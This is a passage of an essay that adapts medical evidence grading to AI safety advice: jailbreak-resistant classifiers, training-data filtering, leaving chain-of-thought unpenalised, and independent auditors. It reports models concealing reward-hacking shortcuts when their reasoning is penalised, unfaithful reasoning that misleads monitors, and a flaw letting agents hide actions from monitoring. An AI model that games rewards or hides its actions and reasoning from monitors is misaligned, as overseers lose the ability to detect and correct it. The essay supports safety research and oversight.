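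Norris would replace good practice statements with several labels that show what each piece of advice rests on, such as basic science, practical experience, professional norms or ethics. This would suit AI safety. For example, if a panel thinks companies shouldn't punish staff for reporting a danger, whether or not this protection reduces accidents, it should present the advice as an ethical principle. If it also claims that the protection prevents accidents, it should grade that claim like any other.

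She also thinks GRADE tends to underrate advice supported by a chain of evidence, even when every link is strong. The arithmetic for causal pathways supports her. If each of five links has a 98% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 90%, compared with 33% if each link has an 80% chance. A long pathway therefore justifies a low rating only if some of its links are doubtful.

### Recommending a practice only in research

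A panel can recommend that people use a practice only as part of a study. The GRADE Working Group sets three conditions for this: there isn't enough evidence to decide for or against the practice, more research could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and the research would be worth its cost. The panel should say what the study ought to measure. It can also firmly advise against using the practice outside the study.

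A hypothetical lie detector for AI models, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal workings, might suit this option. If a company relied on the detector to approve releases and it didn't work, a deceptive model could pass. The panel could recommend that companies run the detector alongside their existing checks, on models that researchers have trained to lie, and record how many it catches. Until they have those results, no company should skip another check because the detector found nothing.

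If a panel can't decide at all, it can say that the evidence is insufficient, as the US Preventive Services Task Force does. The GRADE Working Group prefers a conditional recommendation that explains the panel's doubts, because most readers will study the evidence less carefully than the panel has. AI safety panels should usually make conditional recommendations too, because a small developer that reads "insufficient evidence" beside 60 practices still won't know which ones to adopt.

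### Calculating whether to act or study first

A simple calculation can help the panel choose between these options. Suppose a practice costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of preventing $10 million of harm. Adopting it is worth $1 million on average (30% of $10 million, minus $2 million), which is better than doing nothing, even though the practice will probably fail.

Now suppose the company could find out for certain whether the practice works before paying for it. In the 30% of cases where it works, the company would adopt it and gain $8 million. In the other 70%, it would skip it and lose nothing. The average gain is $2.4 million, which is $1.4 million more than the company would get by adopting the practice blindly, so it shouldn't pay more than $1.4 million for a study.

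Real studies make mistakes, so they are worth less than a perfect one. The study described earlier, for example, finds a benefit for 80% of practices that work and 20% of those that don't. If the company adopted the practice only after a favourable result, it would gain $1.64 million on average. That is $640,000 more than it would gain without the study, so the study is worth at most that much.

The value of certainty also depends on how likely the practice is to work:

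| Chance that it works | Average value of adopting it now | Average value if the company knew first | Most that a study could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$1 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 20% | $0 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| 30% | $1 million | $2.4 million | $1.4 million |
| 50% | $3 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| 90% | $7 million | $7.2 million | $0.2 million |

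Research is most valuable at 20%, where the company can't tell whether to adopt the practice. At 90%, it should adopt the practice without waiting for more research. A panel with a small research budget should therefore spend it on close decisions, which won't always be about the practices with the weakest evidence.

So far the company has had to choose between acting and studying first, but often it can do both. Suppose the costs and benefits above recur every year for five years, and a perfect study takes one year. These are the average results at a 30% chance of success, before paying for the study:

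| Plan | Year 1 | Years 2 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt it and never study it | $1 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| Study it first, then decide | $0 | $9.6 million | $9.6 million |
| Adopt it and study it at once | $1 million | $9.6 million | $10.6 million |

Adopting the practice while studying it is best because the practice is worth adopting on present evidence, and the company can still drop it after a year. If the chance of success were only 10%, adopting it in the first year would lose $1 million on average, so the company should study it first, and the right recommendation would be "only in research."

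The company should also wait if adopting the practice has a large cost that it can't recover. Suppose it must first spend $6 million on new equipment. Adopting and studying at once would then be worth $4.6 million. Studying first would be worth $7.8 million, because the company would buy the equipment only if the practice worked.

Universal adoption can also make a good study impossible. If every developer introduces a reporting channel on the same day, researchers have nobody to compare them with. Starting with randomly chosen teams, as in the study design for reporting channels, avoids this.

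The inputs are guesses, and for catastrophes they can give absurd results. If someone claims that a practice would prevent $100 billion of harm, a 0.01% chance that it works is enough to justify spending almost $10 million on it. People can invent such practices faster than anyone can pay for them. The panel should compare practices aimed at the same disaster, and ask what supports even the 0.01%. No study will settle whether a practice prevents a catastrophe. A study might settle one link in the causal pathway, but doing so is worth less than the tables suggest.

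### Expiry dates

Every recommendation with weak evidence should have an expiry date. Otherwise the list will only grow, as Herley warned, because nobody has to defend the old entries. When the date arrives, the panel should look at any new studies and then renew, change or withdraw the advice.

The review date for a recommendation should depend on how quickly the practice could become outdated. A year may be too long to wait for a filter designed for one model, while advice on protecting whistleblowers could probably go five years without review. The panel should also name events that would trigger an earlier review, such as a successful attack on the filter or a serious incident at a company that had followed the advice.

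If recommendations expire, a useful protection could lapse just because the panel ran out of money to review it. It is safest to keep overdue advice on the list, marked "out of date", so that companies know to check it before relying on it. If the panel asked for a study and nobody ran one, it should also be reluctant to renew the recommendation unchanged. Otherwise, companies could save money by not testing a practice and then cite the lack of tests as a reason to leave the advice alone.

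## Four AI safety recommendations graded step by step

The author assigned the grades in this section in December 2026 as an illustration, and no panel voted on them. Each grade is based on a handful of studies, whereas a real panel would run a full literature search under a published protocol.

The importance ratings in these examples assume that AI help with biological and chemical attacks will cause 100 deaths a year on average, and that AI agents acting against their operators' wishes will cause another 100. Both numbers are invented, so each rating has a range that allows for a true figure ten times lower or higher.

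### Screening for help with biological and chemical weapons

A classifier, in this setting, is a program that reads what a user asks and what the model answers, and stops the answer if it looks dangerous. The claim to grade is this:

*Suppose a company's model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. If the company screens every exchange with classifiers, and updates them when someone publishes a way round, people who aren't experts at attacking models will get at most half as many detailed answers to dangerous questions in the first six months as they would if the company relied on the model's own refusals.*

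Most of the evidence here comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a varied set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and found that classifiers made the model much harder to break, even with kinds of attack new to the classifiers. The classifiers refused an extra 19 of 5,000 real conversations (0.38%) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

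Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) then paid people to attack four versions of the system. The attackers tried to get it to answer eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real requests refused | Computing cost (older version = 100) |
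|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, which checks questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Checks each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check first, costlier check if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, whose cheap check reads the model's internal state | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got all eight answers at the required level of detail.

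The table is good evidence that all four versions are hard to break, but only weak evidence that the last is harder to break than the first, because a single vulnerability is too few to be sure of a trend. If the final version were exactly as weak as the older one, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The table has no row for a model without classifiers, so the comparison in the claim has to come from the 2025 paper.

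| Step | Change | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers compared defences on the same attacks | Start | High |
| Anthropic chose the questions and the scoring method | Down 1 | Moderate |
| Attackers had over 1,700 hours to adapt | None | Moderate |
| The newest model tested is about a year old | None | Moderate |

A stricter panel could object to the "none" for age or the "none" for adaptation. Age would normally lower the rating by one level. I didn't lower it because the four versions guarded three different Claude models, and attackers rarely succeeded against any of them. The judgement on adaptation depends on which attackers the claim covers. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks against the third version. If the claim covered attackers like these, the rating would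 fall to low.

The paper also thanks the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI, a research group, for attacking various versions. An acknowledgment doesn't show what these groups found, so a panel should find out before it raises the rating. It should also look for evidence from a second company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on outside testing and on how well its safeguards resist attacks that seek chemical or biological help.

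For importance, suppose 40% of the 100 deaths come through chatbots that companies run themselves. Halving those deaths would prevent 20 a year, which grades as "high", with a range from 2 (moderate) to 200 (very high).

The side effects look small. The system refuses 0.05% of requests, and if the 2025 cost figure also holds for the older version in the table, the final version adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. But the refusals probably aren't spread evenly, because the part of the system that reads the model's internal state flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of all requests were about biology and every refusal were of a biology request, 5% of biology requests would be refused.

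This is a **strong recommendation** to screen, and to publish the refusal rate for biologists as well as the overall rate, because it has moderate evidence, high importance and small drawbacks. It would become conditional if the refusal rate for biologists were near 5%. The evidence rating would drop if a published jailbreak kept working for novices for weeks.

### Filtering dangerous text out of training data

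Classifiers only protect a model while the company is running it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without classifiers and train it further until it stops refusing. Filtering the training data is supposed to help here, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. The claim is:

*If the developer of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) removes text that would help with biological weapons before training, attackers who retrain the model will get at most half as many correct answers to dangerous questions, six months after release, as they would from the same model trained on everything.*

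*Deep Ignorance* (2025) comes close to testing this directly. The researchers trained models from scratch with and without the dangerous biology text, then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted this much better than models whose safeguards had been added after training. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody pasted it into the prompt.

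This is a controlled experiment, so the evidence starts at high. It loses one level because the models were far smaller than the ones leading companies release. A bigger model would also need much more training text, and filters make mistakes. A filter that catches 99% of 100,000 dangerous documents misses 1,000, and one that catches 99% of a million misses 10,000. (These figures are invented.)

I lowered the evidence another level, to **low**, because real attackers can spend more on retraining than the researchers did, or give the model a search engine. I didn't lower it for self-testing, since the researchers weren't selling the models, or for using a stand-in outcome, since the claim is only about what the model can answer.

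A panel should also ask whether the filter catches the same facts in another form. *Deep Ignorance* includes instructions for a language model to rewrite a scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam. A filter that recognises research papers might let both versions through.

The limited information about larger models is inconclusive. *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi's review of Google's safety report, lists dataset filtering among the company's training safeguards. Google still couldn't rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching its threshold for dangerous biological information. This is a reason for a large developer not to rely on filtering alone, but it doesn't show that filtering fails. There is no unfiltered Argon to compare with, Google may have been filtering for something else, and it is unclear whether "without mitigations" means without the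 filtering.

The importance depends on who does the filtering. If 30% of the 100 deaths come through open-weight models, halving those deaths prevents 15 a year, which is "high" (range 1.5 to 150). Filtering prevents fewer deaths at a company that keeps its weights private and already uses classifiers. In the example above, classifiers cut the deaths through company chatbots from 40 to 20. The attackers who still get through are probably the most skilled, and they can find documents elsewhere. If filtering stopped a quarter of these attackers, it would prevent 5 deaths a year, which is "moderate" (0.5 to 50).

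The two kinds of developer should therefore get different advice:

- Developers of open-weight models get a **conditional recommendation** to filter the data for their next model. They can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them, so it has to happen before release. Retraining an existing model from scratch would cost a great deal for an uncertain benefit.
- Developers with private weights should filter **only in research** for now, for instance by training a filtered and an unfiltered model at two or three sizes and publishing how the gap changes.

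If another team found the same effect in much larger models, the evidence grade would rise to moderate. If the gap shrank steadily as models got larger, the panel should withdraw the advice for large models. It should also check whether filtered models get worse at ordinary medicine, because for many users the safety benefit wouldn't justify a model that can't discuss infections.

### Leaving the model's reasoning alone

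Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have other models read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers.

The trouble starts if the developer also uses the reasoning in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Suppose the score drops whenever the model writes that it is going to cheat. The model can raise its score by cheating less, or by cheating just as much and not writing it down. The claim is:

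*If a developer doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, the model will leave a smaller share of its shortcuts unmentioned at the end of training than it would if the developer penalised any mention of them.*

Google has some evidence on this from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the grader could see the reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the analysis from the company's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. During training, words to do with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

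If the 26% increase reflects the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Anyone tracking only the vocabulary of cheating would have seen a 61% improvement while the model was cheating more. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, so grading the reasoning probably caused the drop.

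An earlier experiment, by Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, gave models questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. Training then rewarded the wrong answer. The researchers counted how often a model exploited the cue without admitting it:

| Preparation before the rewards began | Responses with undetected cheating |
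|---|---|
| Training to admit the influence of cues | 6% |
| None | 88% |
| Training meant to reduce the influence of cues | 99% |

In the bottom row, which is the most relevant, discouraging the behaviour didn't make the model more honest about it and may have made it slightly less honest. The top row shows how much training can change what a model admits, but it tests teaching a model to confess, which is different from leaving its reasoning alone.

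| Evidence | Step | Change | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Two similar runs, with no random assignment | Start | Low |
| Google | A small run stood in for a full-sized one | Down 1 | Very low |
| Turpin and colleagues | Controlled experiment | Start | High |
| Turpin and colleagues | Nobody penalised the reasoning itself | Down 1 | Moderate |
| Turpin and colleagues | Cues in questions stood in for shortcuts in real work | Down 1 | Low |

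The panel takes the higher rating, so the evidence is **low**. Google's tripling is large enough to raise a rating under Core GRADE's cut-offs, but the panel doesn't raise a rating it has already lowered. The mechanism also adds little, because we know that training makes penalised words rarer but not whether the cheating survives, which is what the claim is about.

Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models it later released, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, says OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had. A short or weak penalty may do little damage. That is compatible with the claim, but a developer who discovers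 a similar mistake shouldn't assume the model is ruined.

Importance is harder to rate because it depends on whether reading the reasoning helps. In a UK government simulation described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a monitoring model missed 19% of the logs containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of logs nor the cause. The agent's reasoning may have contained an excuse that convinced the monitor. Exame also mentions tests in which the reasoning exposed problems that the actions didn't.

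Models leave things out even when nobody penalises them. Exame describes a 2025 Anthropic test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one. The practice may also matter less each year. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models can do more without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar decline in monitorability in the UK institute's own tests.

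Suppose 20% of the 100 deaths from uncontrolled agents involve plans that would otherwise show up in the reasoning. By Google's figures, a penalty would hide about 25% more of those plans from the monitors (36.4% minus 11.2%). Not penalizing the reasoning would then prevent 5 deaths a year, which is "moderate", with a range from 0.5 to 50.

Evidence graded low normally leads to a conditional recommendation. Here I would make a **strong recommendation** against penalising the reasoning, because GRADE allows an exception when the benefit is modest and the possible harm is catastrophic. A penalty makes the reasoning tidier, but a developer can get most of that benefit by showing users a summary. The possible harm is that the developer fails to notice a powerful agent planning something dangerous. In its report, as quoted by thezvi, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors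 and urges the rest of the industry to preserve transparent reasoning.

The panel should withdraw this advice if deliberate penalties in several full-sized training runs produce no rise in silent cheating. If monitors kept doing better without the reasoning, its importance would fall to "low".

### Auditors whom the developer neither chooses nor pays

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. The claim here concerns regulators, since a developer can hardly stop choosing its own auditor unless someone else does the choosing:

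*If a regulator assigns auditors to AI developers and pays them a fixed fee from a common fund, those auditors will wrongly pass at least a third fewer dangerous models over two years than auditors whom the developers choose and pay.*

The best evidence is about factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. It covered 473 plants. The 240 in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

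- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

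With the changes, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the trial hadn't simply attracted better auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

Gujarat already had several of the safeguards that people now suggest for AI, but nearly a third of the audits were still false. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

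For pollution, I would rate this evidence high. It is a large randomised trial, other people checked the auditors' readings, and the researchers measured the pollution itself. It then loses two levels on the way to the claim about AI:

1. The trial tested four changes together, and the claim covers only assignment and payment. Duflo and colleagues say they can't separate the effects, and they expect the parts to depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. This brings the rating down to moderate.
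2. The trial took place in another industry, which brings it down to **low**.

The evidence from AI doesn't yet show who should choose or pay auditors. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers a three-week exercise in 2026 in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. This suggests that outsiders with good access can find real problems, but there was no second group of auditors, chosen or paid differently, to compare them with.

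It does show where else independence can fail. OpenAI got a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive parts. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. A regulator could pick the auditors, pay them generously and still learn very little if the developer controlled what they published.

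To grade importance, suppose auditors could catch the dangers behind 20% of the 200 deaths a year, or 40 deaths. If AI auditors gave false passes as often as Gujarat's did, about 12 of those deaths would follow a false pass. Cutting false passes by 80% would expose the dangers behind about 9 of them, and if developers fixed half of those dangers, the practice would prevent about 5 deaths a year. That is "moderate", with a range from 0.5 to 50. The share of dangers that developers would fix is a guess, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Gujarat's regulator could fine a plant or cut off its electricity, which is presumably why the plants responded.

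The panel makes a **conditional recommendation** that regulators that already require audits should assign and pay the auditors, starting with a randomly chosen half of the audits so that they can compare the results. Regulators should budget for higher fees, since the trial paid almost twice the going rate. If repeat checks found the same number of false passes in both halves, the panel should withdraw the recommendation. If the assigned auditors did much better, the evidence would come from AI audits themselves, and its rating could rise to moderate or high.

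### The four grades together

| Practice | Strength of evidence | Importance (deaths prevented a year) | Advice | Review by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen exchanges for biological and chemical weapons help | Moderate | High (2 to 200) | Strong, for | June 2027 |
| Filter training data, open-weight models | Low | High (1.5 to 150) | Conditional, for | December 2027 |
| Filter training data, private models with classifiers | Low | Moderate (0.5 to 50) | Only in research | December 2027 |
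| Penalise what a model writes in its reasoning | Low, that it hides shortcuts | Moderate (0.5 to 50, by not doing it) | Strong, against | June 2027 |
| Assign and pay auditors independently | Low | Moderate (0.5 to 50) | Conditional, for | December 2029 |

The screening and filtering rows share a baseline, so they are easier to compare with each other than with the audit row, which also depends on how many people uncontrolled AI agents will kill.

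The audit grade is the easiest to change. I lowered it one level because the evidence comes from another industry, but a panel can lower it two when the other industry is very different, and there is a decent case for that here. AI auditors often lack the standard procedure and legal limit that pollution auditors work with. A panel could also grade all four of the Gujarat changes as one practice, which would remove the first reduction. In the table, I change one judgement at a time.

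| Judgement | Reductions from "high" | Evidence | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As graded above | 1 for the bundle, 1 for the industry | Low | Conditional |
| AI audits are very unlike pollution audits | 1 for the bundle, 2 for the industry | Very low | Only in research |
| The practice is the whole Gujarat package | 1 for the industry | Moderate | Conditional, for the package |

To help decide between the top two rows, a regulator could run a fairly cheap test in which two teams audit the same model without seeing each other's work. If the teams usually agreed on whether the model was dangerous, repeat checks could catch a dishonest auditor much as they did in Gujarat. If two honest teams often disagreed, the regulator couldn't use a repeat check to tell a false report from a difference of opinion, and the evidence should lose the extra level.

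## Running a grading panel in public

One person graded those four practices, which is fine for an illustration, but a developer asked to spend millions because of a grade will want to know who chose it and whether they had anything to gain. The timetable below shows how a panel could grade ten recommendations in about half a year. The steps mostly follow the practice of medical guideline panels, and the timings are invented.

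| Weeks | Step | What the panel publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Choose members and collect their declarations of interest | Names, selection rules and declarations |
| 5–8 | Write the ten claims and the protocol | Both, with a date |
| 9–16 | Search for studies and summarise them | Every study found, with reasons for exclusions |
| 17–18 | Rate each practice independently | Nothing yet |
| 19–20 | Discuss, then vote | Draft grades, first ratings, votes and dissents |
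| 21–24 | Take public comments | The comments |
| 25–26 | Settle the grades | Final grades and replies to comments |

That is fast compared with the one to two years the US Preventive Services Task Force generally spends on a topic. The panel would need narrow claims and paid staff to do the searching.

### Who pays and who votes

The host should be an organisation that neither builds AI models nor sells advice about them, such as a university or a national academy. A government institute might get company data more easily, but it would sometimes have to grade its own government's advice.

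Developers can reasonably fund the panel if they pay into a common fund, like the one in the Gujarat audit trial, so that no single company can threaten to withdraw its money. Three years of funding in advance would give similar protection against an annoyed charity or minister. The US Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), an influential set of standards for medical panels, bars funders from any role in developing a guideline. It also calls for a chair with no conflicts of interest and for members with conflicts to be a minority.

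Those two rules are hard to meet in AI safety because many specialists work or used to work for developers, or depend on them for access. Even a careful organisation, such as the non-profit evaluator METR, can have many ties to developers. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but AI companies give it access and tokens (credit for using their models), according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* notes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

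SE Gyges (2026) quotes that disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with a flat no. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to step aside, and SE Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the same test. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong. In November 2026, METR published the unwelcome conclusion that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds.

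Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Equity is easier to check than operational dependence, since an evaluator that can't do its research without a company's models arguably already depends on that company.

A grading panel could sort ties like this:

| Tie to a developer affected by the grade | What the person may do |
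|---|---|
| Works there, holds its shares, or lives with someone who does | Give evidence and correct errors, then leave before the discussion |
| Left within three years, or relies on its grants, credits or special access | Discuss and vote, with the tie printed beside the vote |
| Wrote one of the studies | Answer questions about it, but not rate that practice |
| Has publicly campaigned for or against the practice | Discuss and vote, with the tie printed beside the vote |

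The panel can keep people with ties to AI companies in the minority if voters don't have to be specialists in frontier AI. Judging whether a company biased a test by choosing its own questions takes more knowledge of experiments than of language models. Statisticians and hospital safety researchers can do this, with AI specialists explaining the technical parts. The panel should also include people who would bear the side effects of the recommendations, such as a biologist whose questions a filter might refuse.

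Printing panel members' ties lets readers recount the votes without the members who have them. Suppose twelve members vote 7 to 5 to rate the evidence for a filter "moderate" instead of "low", and all five members with ties voted "moderate". Without those five, the vote would have been 5 to 2 for "low". The five may be right, since they probably know the filter best, but readers should know that the grade depends on their votes.

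### First ratings, discussion and votes

Each member should rate every practice alone before the discussion and submit a reason for each rating. The panel should use these first ratings to calculate how far members agree, because agreement after a discussion may only show that somebody was persuasive. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how well AI systems for robots recognise danger, two experts scored each answer independently and then settled their differences. The paper reports the agreement between their initial scores.

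The discussion is still worth having. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals. Four researchers scored each set alone, talked through their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Estimated agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% after, counting only preferences the researchers felt strongly confident about. They compared each person with the pair from the other conversation, so the increase isn't just partners giving in to each other. But some of it must come from leaving out the less confident answers, which a panel can't do because it has to grade the hard practices too.

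Some of the disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. A panel should sort out the misreadings first, because they take minutes to fix and can look like deep disagreements.

Members then vote separately on evidence, importance and the recommendation. The panel might require 70% of votes for a strong recommendation and use the median vote for evidence and importance. Anyone who disagrees should be able to publish a short dissent saying which step they would change. When METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, it reported some disagreements within its team, according to Scripps News. A panel should also report how many members disagreed and why.

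### How far raters agree

Raw agreement can be misleading when most grades are the same, as they probably will be in AI safety. Suppose two people rate the evidence for 100 practices:

| | Second rater: moderate or high | Second rater: low or very low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: moderate or high | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First rater: low or very low | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

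They agree on 90 practices, which sounds excellent. But if each had handed out 10 good grades and 90 bad ones at random, they would have agreed on about 82 anyway (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). The kappa statistic measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If each rater had given 50 good grades and 50 bad ones and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80. The low figure reflects a real problem. A developer would consider spending money on the 15 practices that at least one rater thought had decent evidence, and the raters agreed on only five of those.

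*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) has a more extreme case. An AI judge gave the same safety risk label as the test's author 72.2% of the time. A program that always gave the most common label would have agreed with the author 79.6% of the time. Kappa was 0.14, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the judge matched none of the author's 11 labels that indicated a risk.

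A panel that grades evidence on four levels should measure agreement with weighted kappa, which treats "low" against "very low" as a smaller disagreement than "high" against "very low".

Trained raters agree fairly well when they use GRADE. In a 2013 study by Mustafa and colleagues, 15 members of the GRADE Working Group and 10 students of research methods rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first on overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single pair of raters rose from 0.27 to 0.72 for the members and from 0.31 to 0.66 for the students. Reliability didn't improve further when pairs agreed on a joint rating.

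A 2005 pilot of an early version, run by Atkins and colleagues, had much more mixed results. Kappas for the quality of evidence ranged from 0 to 0.82 across 12 questions, and agreement on what to recommend was poor. An AI safety panel's first results will probably be closer to the pilot's, because its studies vary more and nobody has practised using its rules. The panel should therefore rate five practices as a trial, find the steps where members disagree, and rewrite the rules for those steps before the real grading begins. The rule that lowers evidence from "very different" industries by two levels would be a good one to test first.

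### What a grade sheet must contain

For each practice, the panel should publish a sheet that lets an outsider reproduce the grade. Here is an example, with invented votes, for the classifiers that screen for help with biological and chemical weapons.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The full sentence, with its actor, systems, comparison, outcome and deadline |
| Version | 1, December 2026, for review by June 2027 |
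| Search | The protocol, search terms, studies found and reasons for exclusions |
| Results | Raw counts, such as one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and who paid for each study |
| Evidence | High, down one level because Anthropic chose the questions and the scoring, so moderate |
| Reductions considered and rejected | Time for attackers to adapt; age of the models |
| Importance | 100 deaths × 40% × one half = 20 a year, with a range from 2 to 200 |
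| Side effects | 0.05% of requests refused; rate for biologists unknown |
| First ratings | High 2, moderate 6, low 4 |
| Final vote on evidence | Moderate 9, low 3 (without members who have ties: moderate 6, low 2) |
| Dissent | Three members think novices will soon have the automated attack tools that experts use now |
| Vote on advice | Strong 10, conditional 2 |
| Confidential evidence | None |
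| Use of AI | Models, versions, prompts, and what people checked |
| What would change the grade | A published jailbreak that keeps working for novices for weeks |

The row for rejected reductions is easy to leave out, but it shows which problems a panel considered, and two panels that made the same reductions may have considered different ones. Raw counts are more useful than a phrase like "highly effective" because readers can redo the calculations from them.

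Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a related argument about outside investigations of AI companies. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra, who works at METR, admits that METR's report on an attack by OpenAI's agents included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code.

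The panel can test a sheet by hiding the grades and asking two outsiders to work them out from the rest. If they can't, the sheet is missing information.

### Comments, appeals and updates

Four weeks of public comment should be enough for ten sheets. The panel should answer each substantive point, though one reply can cover all copies of the same letter. It also needs to keep the draft online, so that anyone can see which grades rose after a company complained. METR (2026) did this with a review of Anthropic's February risk report, keeping the original and updated versions public with an appendix on the differences.

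Appeals need narrower grounds than comments, or every developer with a bad grade will appeal. NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments, hears appeals against its technology appraisals on the grounds that it acted unfairly, exceeded its powers, or reached a conclusion that is unreasonable given the evidence. An AI safety panel could copy these grounds almost word for word. People who didn't vote on the grade should decide the appeal, and a company that brings new evidence should have to publish it.

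Each sheet already has a review date and a list of events that would bring the review forward. The panel should name someone to watch for those events and let anyone report one. The panel would then say within 30 days whether the new study or incident could change the grade. Most won't, and a two-sentence note is enough for those.

### Evidence that can't be published

Some of the best evidence about safety practices is internal to companies, and some of it should stay internal. A full account of how a filter fails, for instance, would also show people how to get around it. But a panel that sees only public evidence can get its grades badly wrong. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version of that report for METR. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's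 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A panel working from the public version would probably have graded that monitoring too generously.

The public version of the same report also sounded more certain about the pace of research than the private one. It said AI was speeding up Anthropic's work significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

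Suppose public tests suggest that a monitoring system works, but confidential logs show that it misses many real violations. A panel could ignore confidential evidence like this, let trusted readers see it and adjust the grade, or publish two grades.

| Option | What the panel publishes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Moderate | The grade is wrong, and some people know it |
| Trusted readers | Low | Nobody else can see why |
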